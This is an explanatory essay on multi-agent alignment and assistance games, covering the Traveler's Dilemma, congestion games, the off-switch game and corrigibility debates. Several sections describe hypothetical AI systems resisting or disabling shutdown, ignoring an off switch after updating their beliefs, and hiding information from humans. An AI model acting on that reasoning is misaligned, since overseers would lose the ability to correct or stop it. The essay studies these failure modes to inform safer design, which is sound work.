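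Caring about the other agent's payoff helps less here than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version with whole numbers, an agent that lowers its quality by 1 raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, so both choosing 7 is an equilibrium if each gives the other's payoff a weight above 1/3. But both choosing 0 remains an equilibrium, because an agent that raises its quality alone doesn't improve the service. In the version with steps of 0.001, lowering quality by one step raises the agent's own payoff by 0.009 and lowers the other's by 0.011, so the necessary weight is about 0.82. As the steps become smaller, the necessary weight approaches 1.

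People may not keep undercutting each other down to 0. Apt and Schäfer note that people in experiments often cooperate in this game, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect less cooperation from AI agents, because typical learning algorithms that optimize only the learner's own utility would end up at 0.

This kind of collapse is sometimes good for everyone else. Two firms that sell the same product earn the most in total if they share the market at a high price, but either can take nearly all the sales by charging slightly less. The gain to the firm that cuts its price is almost exactly the loss to its rival, so the cut is worthwhile for a firm that puts any weight below 1 on its rival's profit. If the firms set prices only once, even a little self-interest protects their customers from the high price.

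### Measuring how far apart two utility functions are

To say that two utility functions are almost the same, we need a comparison that doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers. Sourbut and colleagues first shift each function so that it is centred on zero, then divide it by a measure of its size. The rescaled functions are identical if and only if the originals represent the same preferences. They define alignment as 1 minus half the distance between the rescaled functions, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.

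In the example of the two self-driving cars, each car chooses between the motorway and the beach road. The first car mostly wants the motorway, but its passenger would most like to have the beach road to themselves. The passenger's utilities range from 2 to 4 and the car's from 0 to 6, so both have a midpoint of 3. To put both on a scale from −1 to 1, we subtract 3 from each utility, then divide the passenger's by 1 and the car's by 3.

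| First car's road | Second car's road | Passenger | Car | Passenger, rescaled | Car, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Motorway | Beach road | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Beach road | Motorway | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Beach road | Beach road | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The largest gap between the rescaled columns is 4/3, when the first car has the beach road to itself, so the alignment between the car and its passenger is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Sourbut and colleagues use the largest gap in this example because it is easy to calculate, but their theory requires a measure that takes every outcome into account, such as a root-mean-square distance. They measure the alignment of a whole group similarly, by comparing each agent with an imaginary agent that wants the highest total for the group.

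Sourbut and colleagues use the Traveler's Dilemma to prove that high alignment by this measure doesn't guarantee a good result. As the number of quality levels grows, the agents' alignment with each other approaches 1, but their principals lose almost everything they could have had. This happens even if each agent has exactly the same preferences as its principal and never makes a mistake.

People can lose out through failures of cooperation, alignment or calibration. Suppose two bands of hunter-gatherers share all their food. A day is worth 2 to each band if both gather fruit, 10 if both hunt a mammoth, and 1 if only one band hunts. The bands want the same thing, but they may both gather fruit because each expects the other to, which is a failure of cooperation. If each band instead sends a robot that prefers fruit to meat, the robots will gather fruit however well they cooperate, which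 is a failure of alignment.

Calibration concerns how much each person counts. Suppose the bands stop sharing, and each robot wants exactly what its band wants. The robots hunt the mammoth together, but they must also divide the meat. If their joint plan gives one band's wishes ten times as much weight as the other's, that band may get nearly all the meat. This can be Pareto optimal, since giving the other band more would leave less for the first, but it may be far from the best result for the two bands together.

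Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for n people with one agent each, these failures limit what people can lose:

people's loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*(w\* − w) + R

People's loss is how far their average utility falls below the highest possible average. In the alignment term, IAᵢ is the alignment between person i and that person's agent, m̂ᵢ is the size of person i's utilities, and K is a constant that depends on how we measure distance. In the cooperation term, w\* − w is how far the agents fall short of their own highest average, and r\* converts the agents' units into people's. The calibration term, R, is zero if the agents' utilities are in the same proportions as people's, or if all the agents share one utility function and so have no conflicting wishes to weigh.

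A shared utility function therefore removes one source of loss but leaves the other two. If people disagree, a shared function can't match all their preferences, which makes the alignment term larger. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the cooperation term is small when the agents' utility functions are almost the same. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the whole loss comes from that term.

Small mistakes can be as harmful as small differences in goals. Sourbut and colleagues describe games whose only equilibrium is ideal for everyone. Agents in these games that fall slightly short of their best responses can still end up with almost the worst possible result. In many other games, small mistakes do little damage.

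Their simulations were more encouraging. They generated random games with about ten outcomes, held three of their four measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. People's average welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. Larger games, with up to about a thousand outcomes, showed the same general pattern. But markets and other kinds of competition often contain long chains of small temptations like the one in the Traveler's Dilemma, which a random game is unlikely to have. The averages are therefore weak evidence that nearly identical goals would be safe in those settings.

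The model assumes that each person has exactly one agent and that people take no actions themselves. It covers single choices rather than long interactions. Calculating the measures exactly also requires knowing everyone's utility for every outcome. When Sourbut and colleagues estimated the measures from a sample of outcomes, their estimates were much more accurate for alignment than for capability. Capability is harder to estimate because it depends on how much better an agent could have done, and people may never see the alternatives.

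### When caring about everyone makes the worst case worse

In congestion games, agents who care more about the total do not always achieve a better one. Each player chooses which roads, machines or network links to use, and these slow down as more players use them. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, study players who put a weight of α on everyone else's costs. They build on a proof by Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) that the price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) in games where delays grow linearly with the number of users. This gives 2.5 for selfish players (α = 0), 2.8 for α = 1/2, and 3 when every player minimises the total cost (α = 1). In the last case the players share a utility function, yet the total cost in their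 worst equilibrium can be three times the lowest possible.

An example with three drivers shows how this happens. Driving along road A1, A2 or A3 takes one minute per driver on that road, and driving along B1, B2 or B3 takes half a minute per driver on that road. Each driver can take a short or a long route.

| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
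| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three take their short routes, nobody shares a road and each drive takes 1.5 minutes, for a total of 4.5. If all three take their long routes, each A road has two drivers and each drive takes 4.5 minutes, for a total of 13.5. If driver 1 alone then switches to the short route, driver 1 saves half a minute but driver 3 loses the same amount, because they now share B1. The total is still 13.5, so a driver who wants to minimise the total has no reason to switch.

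A selfish driver would switch to save half a minute. That would make the short routes even more attractive to the other two, and all three would end up on them. The altruistic drivers stay where they are because each one considers the harm that switching would do if the others kept their routes. As Chen and colleagues explain, an altruistic player regards more situations as stable than a selfish one does.

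The result can be far worse when players share costs. Suppose two companies each pay half the price of a $1,000 server, although a $1 server would do the job equally well. A selfish company would move to the cheap server and save $499. A company that wanted to minimise total spending would stay, because the other would still be paying for the expensive server and the total would rise to $1,001. Chen and colleagues find that, in games of this kind, the price of anarchy has no upper limit when everyone minimises the total.

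These are cases of miscoordination, much like both players choosing Lo in Hi-Lo, and the drivers could avoid theirs by talking to each other first. The best equilibrium improves as players become more altruistic, even though altruism can also make a very bad equilibrium possible. For the games with straight-line delays, Chen and colleagues prove that the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible, so with full altruism the best equilibrium is optimal.

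In other congestion games, altruism improves even the worst equilibrium. If there are so many users that no single one noticeably affects the delays, and delays rise in a straight line with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/(3 + 2α − α²), which falls from 4/3 for selfish users (α = 0) to 1 for fully altruistic ones (α = 1). *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) shows that when fully altruistic players each pick one machine from the same set, every equilibrium in which they don't randomise is also optimal, under a mild condition on the delays.

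But these results can depend on everyone being equally altruistic. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) notes that on some road networks, a mix of altruistic and selfish users can make traffic worse than if everyone were selfish. A company that programmed its self-driving cars to reduce everyone's delays could therefore worsen congestion if other cars were still routed selfishly.

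### Remedies for small differences

When agents meet repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other does. Suppose a payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff now. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round, so defecting gains nothing if γ is at least 1/3. In the Traveler's Dilemma with whole numbers, an agent that drops to 6 gets 10 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 9 in every round, so a γ of at least 1/8 is enough. With a bonus of 0.02 and steps of 0.001, a γ of about 0.0013 is enough.

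Repetition works especially well for agents with almost the same goal, because the gain from undercutting is tiny while the loss from a breakdown in cooperation is as large as before. Putting some weight on the other agent's payoff also helps. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weight of 0.2 is too small to produce cooperation in a single round, but it lowers the γ needed for cooperation in the repeated game from 1/3 to 1/7.

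Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the agents can see what the other did and expect to meet again. Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example of a game that isn't repeated. Repetition also creates many new equilibria, including bad ones, so the agents still have to settle on a good one. Cooperation can also break down suddenly. Conitzer and a colleague simulated players in a social network who hear about defections from one another, and found that a gradual change in conditions could take the group from full cooperation to none.

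Commitment can work even if the agents meet only once. Suppose one agent in the Traveler's Dilemma proves that it will choose 7 whatever happens. The other agent's best response is 6, which gives it 10 and leaves the first with 6. Both do better than the 2 they would otherwise get, and the overall quality is 6 out of 7. This works because the other agent also cares about quality and exploits the commitment only slightly. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who commits to cooperating gets 0.

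Players in a prisoner's dilemma need commitments that depend on what the other player does. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that can read the other player's code. It cooperates 1% of the time regardless of that code, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until one of them cooperates without simulating further. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Unlike a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, this one can cooperate with a program written differently. But each player must be sure that the code it reads is the code the other will run.

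If neither side wants to commit first, they can take turns giving up options, as countries do when they disarm. Each must be able to check that the other has done its part, and neither side can stand to gain by stopping halfway. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this isn't always possible, and that determining whether it is can be computationally very hard. AI agents may have an advantage because they could take turns adding lines of code that rule out certain strategies.

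Agents can also change their incentives by promising to hand over part of what they win. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma gives the other a share t of its payoff, cooperation becomes dominant when t is above 1/4. Selfish players have good reason to sign such a contract beforehand, because each then gets 3 instead of 1. Apt and Schäfer describe an equivalent arrangement in which a designer divides each outcome's total payoff among the players without adding any money.

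In the Traveler's Dilemma, the agents only need to pool the bonus. If they always split it equally, neither gains by undercutting the other. With a bonus of 0.02, neither has to hand over more than 0.01. Both choosing 0 would still be an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

Transfers require a payoff that one agent can give to another, such as money, and a way to measure the payoff and enforce the contract. The agents' utility must also depend on what they receive. Two companies could agree to share their profits, but this would not change how their AI agents behave if the agents' utility depended only on sales.

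Tolls work in a similar way. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging road users for the delay they cause others. Setting such tolls requires knowing how much money people would pay to save time. When traffic consists of many tiny users, the tolls can lead selfish drivers to the best traffic pattern. They may fail when there are a few large users and the toll depends on current traffic. If all three drivers in the earlier example are on their long routes, driver 1 would save half a minute by switching but would pay for the half-minute of delay this causes driver 3, so driver 1 would still have no reason to switch.

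## Giving a machine the human's own reward function

A designer could avoid small differences between a person's utility function and a machine's by not writing a separate function for the machine. The machine's goal would be to maximise the person's utility function, whatever that is. It would have to find out what the person wants, but it would have no other aims in the meantime.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained this idea to a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued against the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, which it will pursue even if the designer stated it wrongly. He proposed instead that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. Under his proposal, the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them ultimately from human behaviour, meaning everything people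 do, say and choose.

A group that included Russell had already formalized the idea mathematically. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with a robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee. If the robot copied their goals, it would want coffee for itself and might take the last cup. Because the wish for coffee is an indexical preference, the robot should want the person to have coffee rather than want it for itself.

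### The assistance game

In the formal model, a human H and a robot R act in the same environment and share the human's reward function. This function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and each player tries to maximise the expected total. The game is written as M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where the R in {Θ, R} is the reward function.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world |
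| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions |
| Θ | the possible values of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants |
| R | the reward both players get, which depends on the state, both actions and θ |
| P₀ | the probabilities of the starting states and values of θ |
| γ | how much a reward counts if it comes one step later |

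The human knows θ, while the robot starts out knowing only how likely each possible value is. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, so the robot can learn about θ from what the human does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though most later work calls it an assistance game. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals by watching them, and assumes they act as if they were alone. But making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game, the human has an incentive to teach like this because the robot's later actions count towards the human's reward. The robot has an incentive to learn because its reward depends on the parameter θ, which it can't see. The designer therefore doesn't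 have to add teaching or learning as separate goals.

### Paperclips and staples

In an example from the same paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

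An expert who ignored the robot would make two paperclips if θ were above 1/2 and two staples if it were below. They would make one of each only if θ were exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two paperclips will conclude that θ lies between 1/2 and 1, with an average of 3/4. It will make 90 paperclips, which it expects to be worth 67.5, rather than 50 of each, which are worth 50 whatever θ is. If it sees one of each, it will conclude that θ is 1/2 and make 50 of each.

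Suppose the human slightly prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.52.

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 × 0.52 = 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 × 0.48 = 44.16 |

The human does best by making one of each. This gives up 0.04 on the human's own turn, but the robot's output is then worth 50 instead of 46.8. In general, making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ and making one of each leads to 51, so the human should make two paperclips only when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, two staples are best only when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between these points the human should signal indifference by making one of each, even though the human is almost never exactly indifferent.

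The robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows that the human is doing this, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The equilibrium yields an average of about 69.27 over all values of θ, compared with 69 if the human acts as an expert. The gain is small because few people are so nearly indifferent, but it is close to the maximum, since a robot that knew θ from the start would average only 69.28.

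Teaching made a clearer difference in an experiment where a simulated human steered a robot around a grid before the robot acted alone. An expert demonstration went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstration also visited other valuable places. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two on 500 randomly chosen reward functions, and the robot did significantly better after the instructive one. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly competent but not perfect, because many goals can lead to the same perfect demonstration.

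### Finding the best pair of strategies

Planning for a team whose members know different things is generally NEXP-complete, but assistance games are easier because θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. We can imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that names an action for every possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this coordinator can do as well as any pair of strategies while tracking only the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ.

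This reduces a two-agent problem to a single-agent problem, which is often still hard. With ten possible values of θ and five human actions, the coordinator has almost ten million rules to choose from at each step.

The method also assumes that both players will follow the coordinator's plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". They leave how a person and a robot would settle on the same plan to future work. In the office supplies example, the robot might take two staples to mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips to mean "make staples". A human who knew this would use the same reversed code, and neither player could gain by changing alone. The average would be about 68.3, only slightly below the best. But if the human used the normal code and the robot the reversed one, the average would fall to about 25. Few people would reverse the code in this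 example, but many signals have no natural meaning, as the Hanabi players found with their hints.

### The off-switch game

The best-known argument for assistance games is that a robot uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering an action worth U to the human. The robot doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

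A rational human who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. If the robot decides alone, it gets max(E[U], 0), the better of acting and switching itself off. The robot should wait because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether U, the action's value to the human, is positive or negative. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 80% and −20 with probability 20%. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting is worth 8 because the human will prevent the bad outcome. The robot doesn't need a separate instruction to obey the switch, because its goal is to maximize the human's utility and the human's decision is evidence about that utility.

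The argument weakens if people make mistakes, especially when the robot is confident that the action is good. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 1/3. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth 10, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should wait only if e is below about 2%.

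When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast this probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty raises Δ if the human is more likely to allow better actions. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is never strictly better, and any chance of a human mistake makes waiting worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot learns from the human's stated preferences: if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

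Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't make a robot safe just by making it as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot that has no idea is of little use. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

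*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later extension of the model in which even an aligned agent can resist shutdown if it has information the human lacks. In the original model, the robot can learn about U only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

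### Fully updated deference

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, think this last possibility defeats the argument. They call it the problem of fully updated deference, where "updated" means that the machine has revised its beliefs in light of the evidence. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the objection and includes a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

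In the post's example, an AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and rules them out when its programmer shouts and runs for the off switch. If it guesses between the other two goals, it has a 50% chance of being right, whereas if it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they want. The AI should accept being switched off if it expects people to achieve more than half of what it could achieve with the right goal. With a thousand equally likely goals left instead of two, people would only have to achieve more than a thousandth.

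But the AI could also resist being switched off, find out which goal is right and then pursue it. If it is more capable than people, it will expect this to go better than leaving the job to them. So its uncertainty gives it a reason to study people, but maybe not to obey them. An AI that foresees this can start resisting before it has learned anything about which goal is right.

This would do no harm if the AI ended up with the right goal, since nobody would need to stop it. But all three of its theories are wrong. People don't want a universe of paperclips or one of staples, yet the AI treats every protest as evidence about which of the three they want. It will never consider that its designers made a mistake, however much it learns.

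*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of this kind. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is always worth 1. The robot has a 10% chance of a programming error that changes the minus sign to a plus. A faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human says and whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These cases lower the human's average payoff by 2.5, more than the human can gain in all the other cases.

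Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on, so it ignores the switch. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to stop when told to, the human can ask for the safe action every time and stop any robot that takes the risky one. The human then gets a payoff of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

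Even a hard-coded switch fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound robot shut down, which achieves nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing leaves it nearly indifferent, so it will accept the switch if avoiding it has a tiny disadvantage, but will avoid the switch if doing so has a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

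The off-switch theorem doesn't cover Carey's faulty robot, because it assumes the robot's beliefs about U are correct. In an assistance game, the robot's reward function is by definition the human's true one, but a real robot can only maximise its own model of that function. If the model is wrong, the robot and the human no longer share a utility function. Carey recommends a shutdown module small enough for programmers to verify, which would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors, and thinks an assistance game could probably accommodate one.

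*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a different remedy. It proves that maximising a single reward function can't guarantee all the usual requirements for corrigibility in a broad class of problems, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It therefore gives the agent several reward functions in order of priority, and the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety ones. Such an agent doesn't rely on being uncertain, but its utility function is no longer exactly the human's.

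### Russell's replies

Russell answered that MIRI's example has little to do with off switches. An AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a prior probability of zero. Evidence can raise a very small probability but never a probability of zero. Suppose the true goal starts with a probability of one in a million, and people are ten times as likely to protest if it is true as if it isn't. After six independent protests, the odds are about even. An AI that begins with broad uncertainty would gradually approach the right goal, and meanwhile it would act cautiously and ask permission.

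Yudkowsky replied that an AI would stop learning, even if it was still uncertain, once it expected more evidence to be worth less than the effort of getting it. It would then act on the average of the goals it hadn't ruled out. He expects that average to be far from what people want under any learning rule anyone can currently write down.

Russell also argued that if the AI maximises a function that is 0.1% different from the true one, people should still get at least 99.9% of the best possible result, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. This is roughly true if the difference is small for every possible outcome. If the AI's function U′ is never more than ε away from the true function U, then the best outcome under U′ is at most 2ε worse for people than the best outcome under U. The collapse in the Traveler's Dilemma can't happen here, because it takes two agents undercutting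 each other. But the guarantee fails if U′ is accurate only for familiar situations and badly wrong about some outcome that nobody has seen and that the AI could bring about.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much designers gain by having a machine learn human values instead of writing them down. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody could guess the answer, but writing down a method that provably finds it is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but argued that if the rule contained a mistake, the AI would still not let anyone correct it.

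Russell held that the original off-switch argument still applies to an AI that wants to keep observing people. If the observation is certain to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. If it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask. This works as long as the AI's idea of harm is roughly right, which again depends on the prior.

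I find Russell more convincing about machines that are merely ignorant, and the critics more convincing about machines that are badly designed. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to listen to people as long as they can still tell it something it treats as relevant. It protects much less against a mistake in how the machine interprets what they say, which is when an off switch is most needed.

### What the machine expects people to do

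A robot can be impossible to correct even if it considers the right goal quite likely. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will add the third and the robot will add the fourth. The person may want a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

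Suppose the robot expects the person to act as an expert working alone. Such an expert always places a block at the side if they want the wide shape, and does so half the time if they want the tall shape. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is b, it rises to 2b/(1 + b) when the person places a block at the side. This is still below 1/2 if b is below 1/3. With b = 0.2, for example, it rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the tall shape. The person therefore can't get the wide shape with either move.

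A robot that expects the person to teach does better. It reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put a block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that such a robot learns the goal in one step, whatever its initial beliefs, if the person is perfectly rational and can signal each goal without giving up any reward. Their method also quickly finds the best pair of strategies in games of this kind.

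But the robot has to be right about whether the person is trying to teach it. Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't trying to teach may well place the first block at the side, and this robot would then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this concern, but reply that such a robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

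### Assistants in larger games

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, usually with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human could see a plan of the house. Both players gained a point for each correct change to a block and lost one for each mistake.

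A standard learning algorithm called PPO failed at this. Most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but it meant the assistant no longer shared the human's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building in order to do the work itself.

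The AssistanceZero algorithm learns to predict the plan and the human's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for useful moves. Tests with a simulated human, which combined imitation of real players with planning, compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
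| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions real people needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. As the theory predicts, AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed others itself.

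These results show that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than before, which partly answers the doubt about whether anyone could train a modern AI to play them. They don't test the objection about wrong priors, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the actions and another model judging whether the assistant had completed a task it wasn't told about at the start. Any mistakes the judge made would become part of the assistant's goal.

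The Minecraft assistant could see everything in the world except the plan. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study the case where human and assistant each see only part of the world. They prove that the best assistant must sometimes keep information from the human, even if it shares the human's goal perfectly and could act just as well without hiding anything. For example, an assistant that can't speak and knows that a road is flooded might blank out that road on the driver's map. The driver loses some of the map but learns to avoid the road, which is more important.

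An assistant may also hide information to find out what someone likes, or to simplify a choice for someone who makes more mistakes when given all the details. The first reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they want. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's overall strategy doesn't reduce the human's information, though it may require the human to use an unnatural code. Since an assistant with the right goal may still hide information, a badly designed one would be harder to recognise.

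Playing an assistance game well can also take too much computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats many times while the human's preferences change. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion joint plans. The paper gives efficient learning methods that, over time, achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward the best fixed joint plan would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Many games will be easier than this worst case.

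Their method also deals with the coordination problem that the 2016 paper left open. The human works out a good joint plan, follows their own half of it and rarely changes it, which gives the assistant time to learn the other half. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the average shortfall per round from the 63% level shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, instead of 1/T^¼. Ignoring constant factors, the assistant needs about a hundred rounds with a code to get as close to that level as it would in ten thousand without one. But the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, and it doesn't cover preferences that change in response to what the assistant does.

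## Merging two utility functions into one

In an assistance game, only the machine has to take on someone else's goal. But two AIs with different goals and similar strength will probably each insist on some influence over their shared goal. Dai proposed that they build a successor that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* is a compromise of this kind. A theorem in economics supports the weighted average, but it assumes that the parties agree about the facts and doesn't determine the weights.

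### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that any compromise meeting a few conditions must be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. The parties' rankings of gambles and the compromise ranking must all fit expected utility theory, and everyone must assign the same probabilities. The compromise must also respect unanimity, which means that if every party ranks one gamble at least as high as another, the compromise must too, and it must rank that gamble strictly higher if at least one party does.

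*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example in which a robot hands out fruit to Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. Both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In another, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, while the other gets a coconut. In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which gamble the robot picks, so the robot must be indifferent too.

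Let V be the robot's utility function, with V = 0 when both get coconuts. The first gamble is worth ½V(both) and the second is worth ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Bob). Since these are equal,

V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob).

When Bob gets a coconut in every outcome, the robot has to rank gambles exactly as Ann does. V(only Ann) is therefore Ann's utility, on a scale where a coconut is zero, times some positive weight. V(only Bob) is likewise a positive multiple of Bob's utility, so V is a weighted sum of their utilities.

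*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses a geometric argument about a machine that acts for two parties. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one party's expected utility on each axis. The machine can also choose randomly between two policies, which yields any point on the line segment between them, so the points fill a convex region. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this region. A straight line can touch the region at that point without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights on the two parties' utilities in the sum that the policy maximizes.

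Every point on the edge has weights of this kind, including the point where the machine ignores one party, so the parties can't use the theorem to choose a point. The weights also depend on the units of the two utility functions, which are arbitrary. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can always choose units that make both weights equal to 1.

The result holds approximately even if unanimity is imperfect. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a compromise violates the unanimity conditions by at most some amount, its utility function is within half that amount of a weighted sum.

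### When the successor drops one goal

Dai soon found cases in which AIs would refuse to merge into a weighted-sum maximiser. In the first, from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008), one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if, for example, they fight a ruinous war or each convert half the universe.

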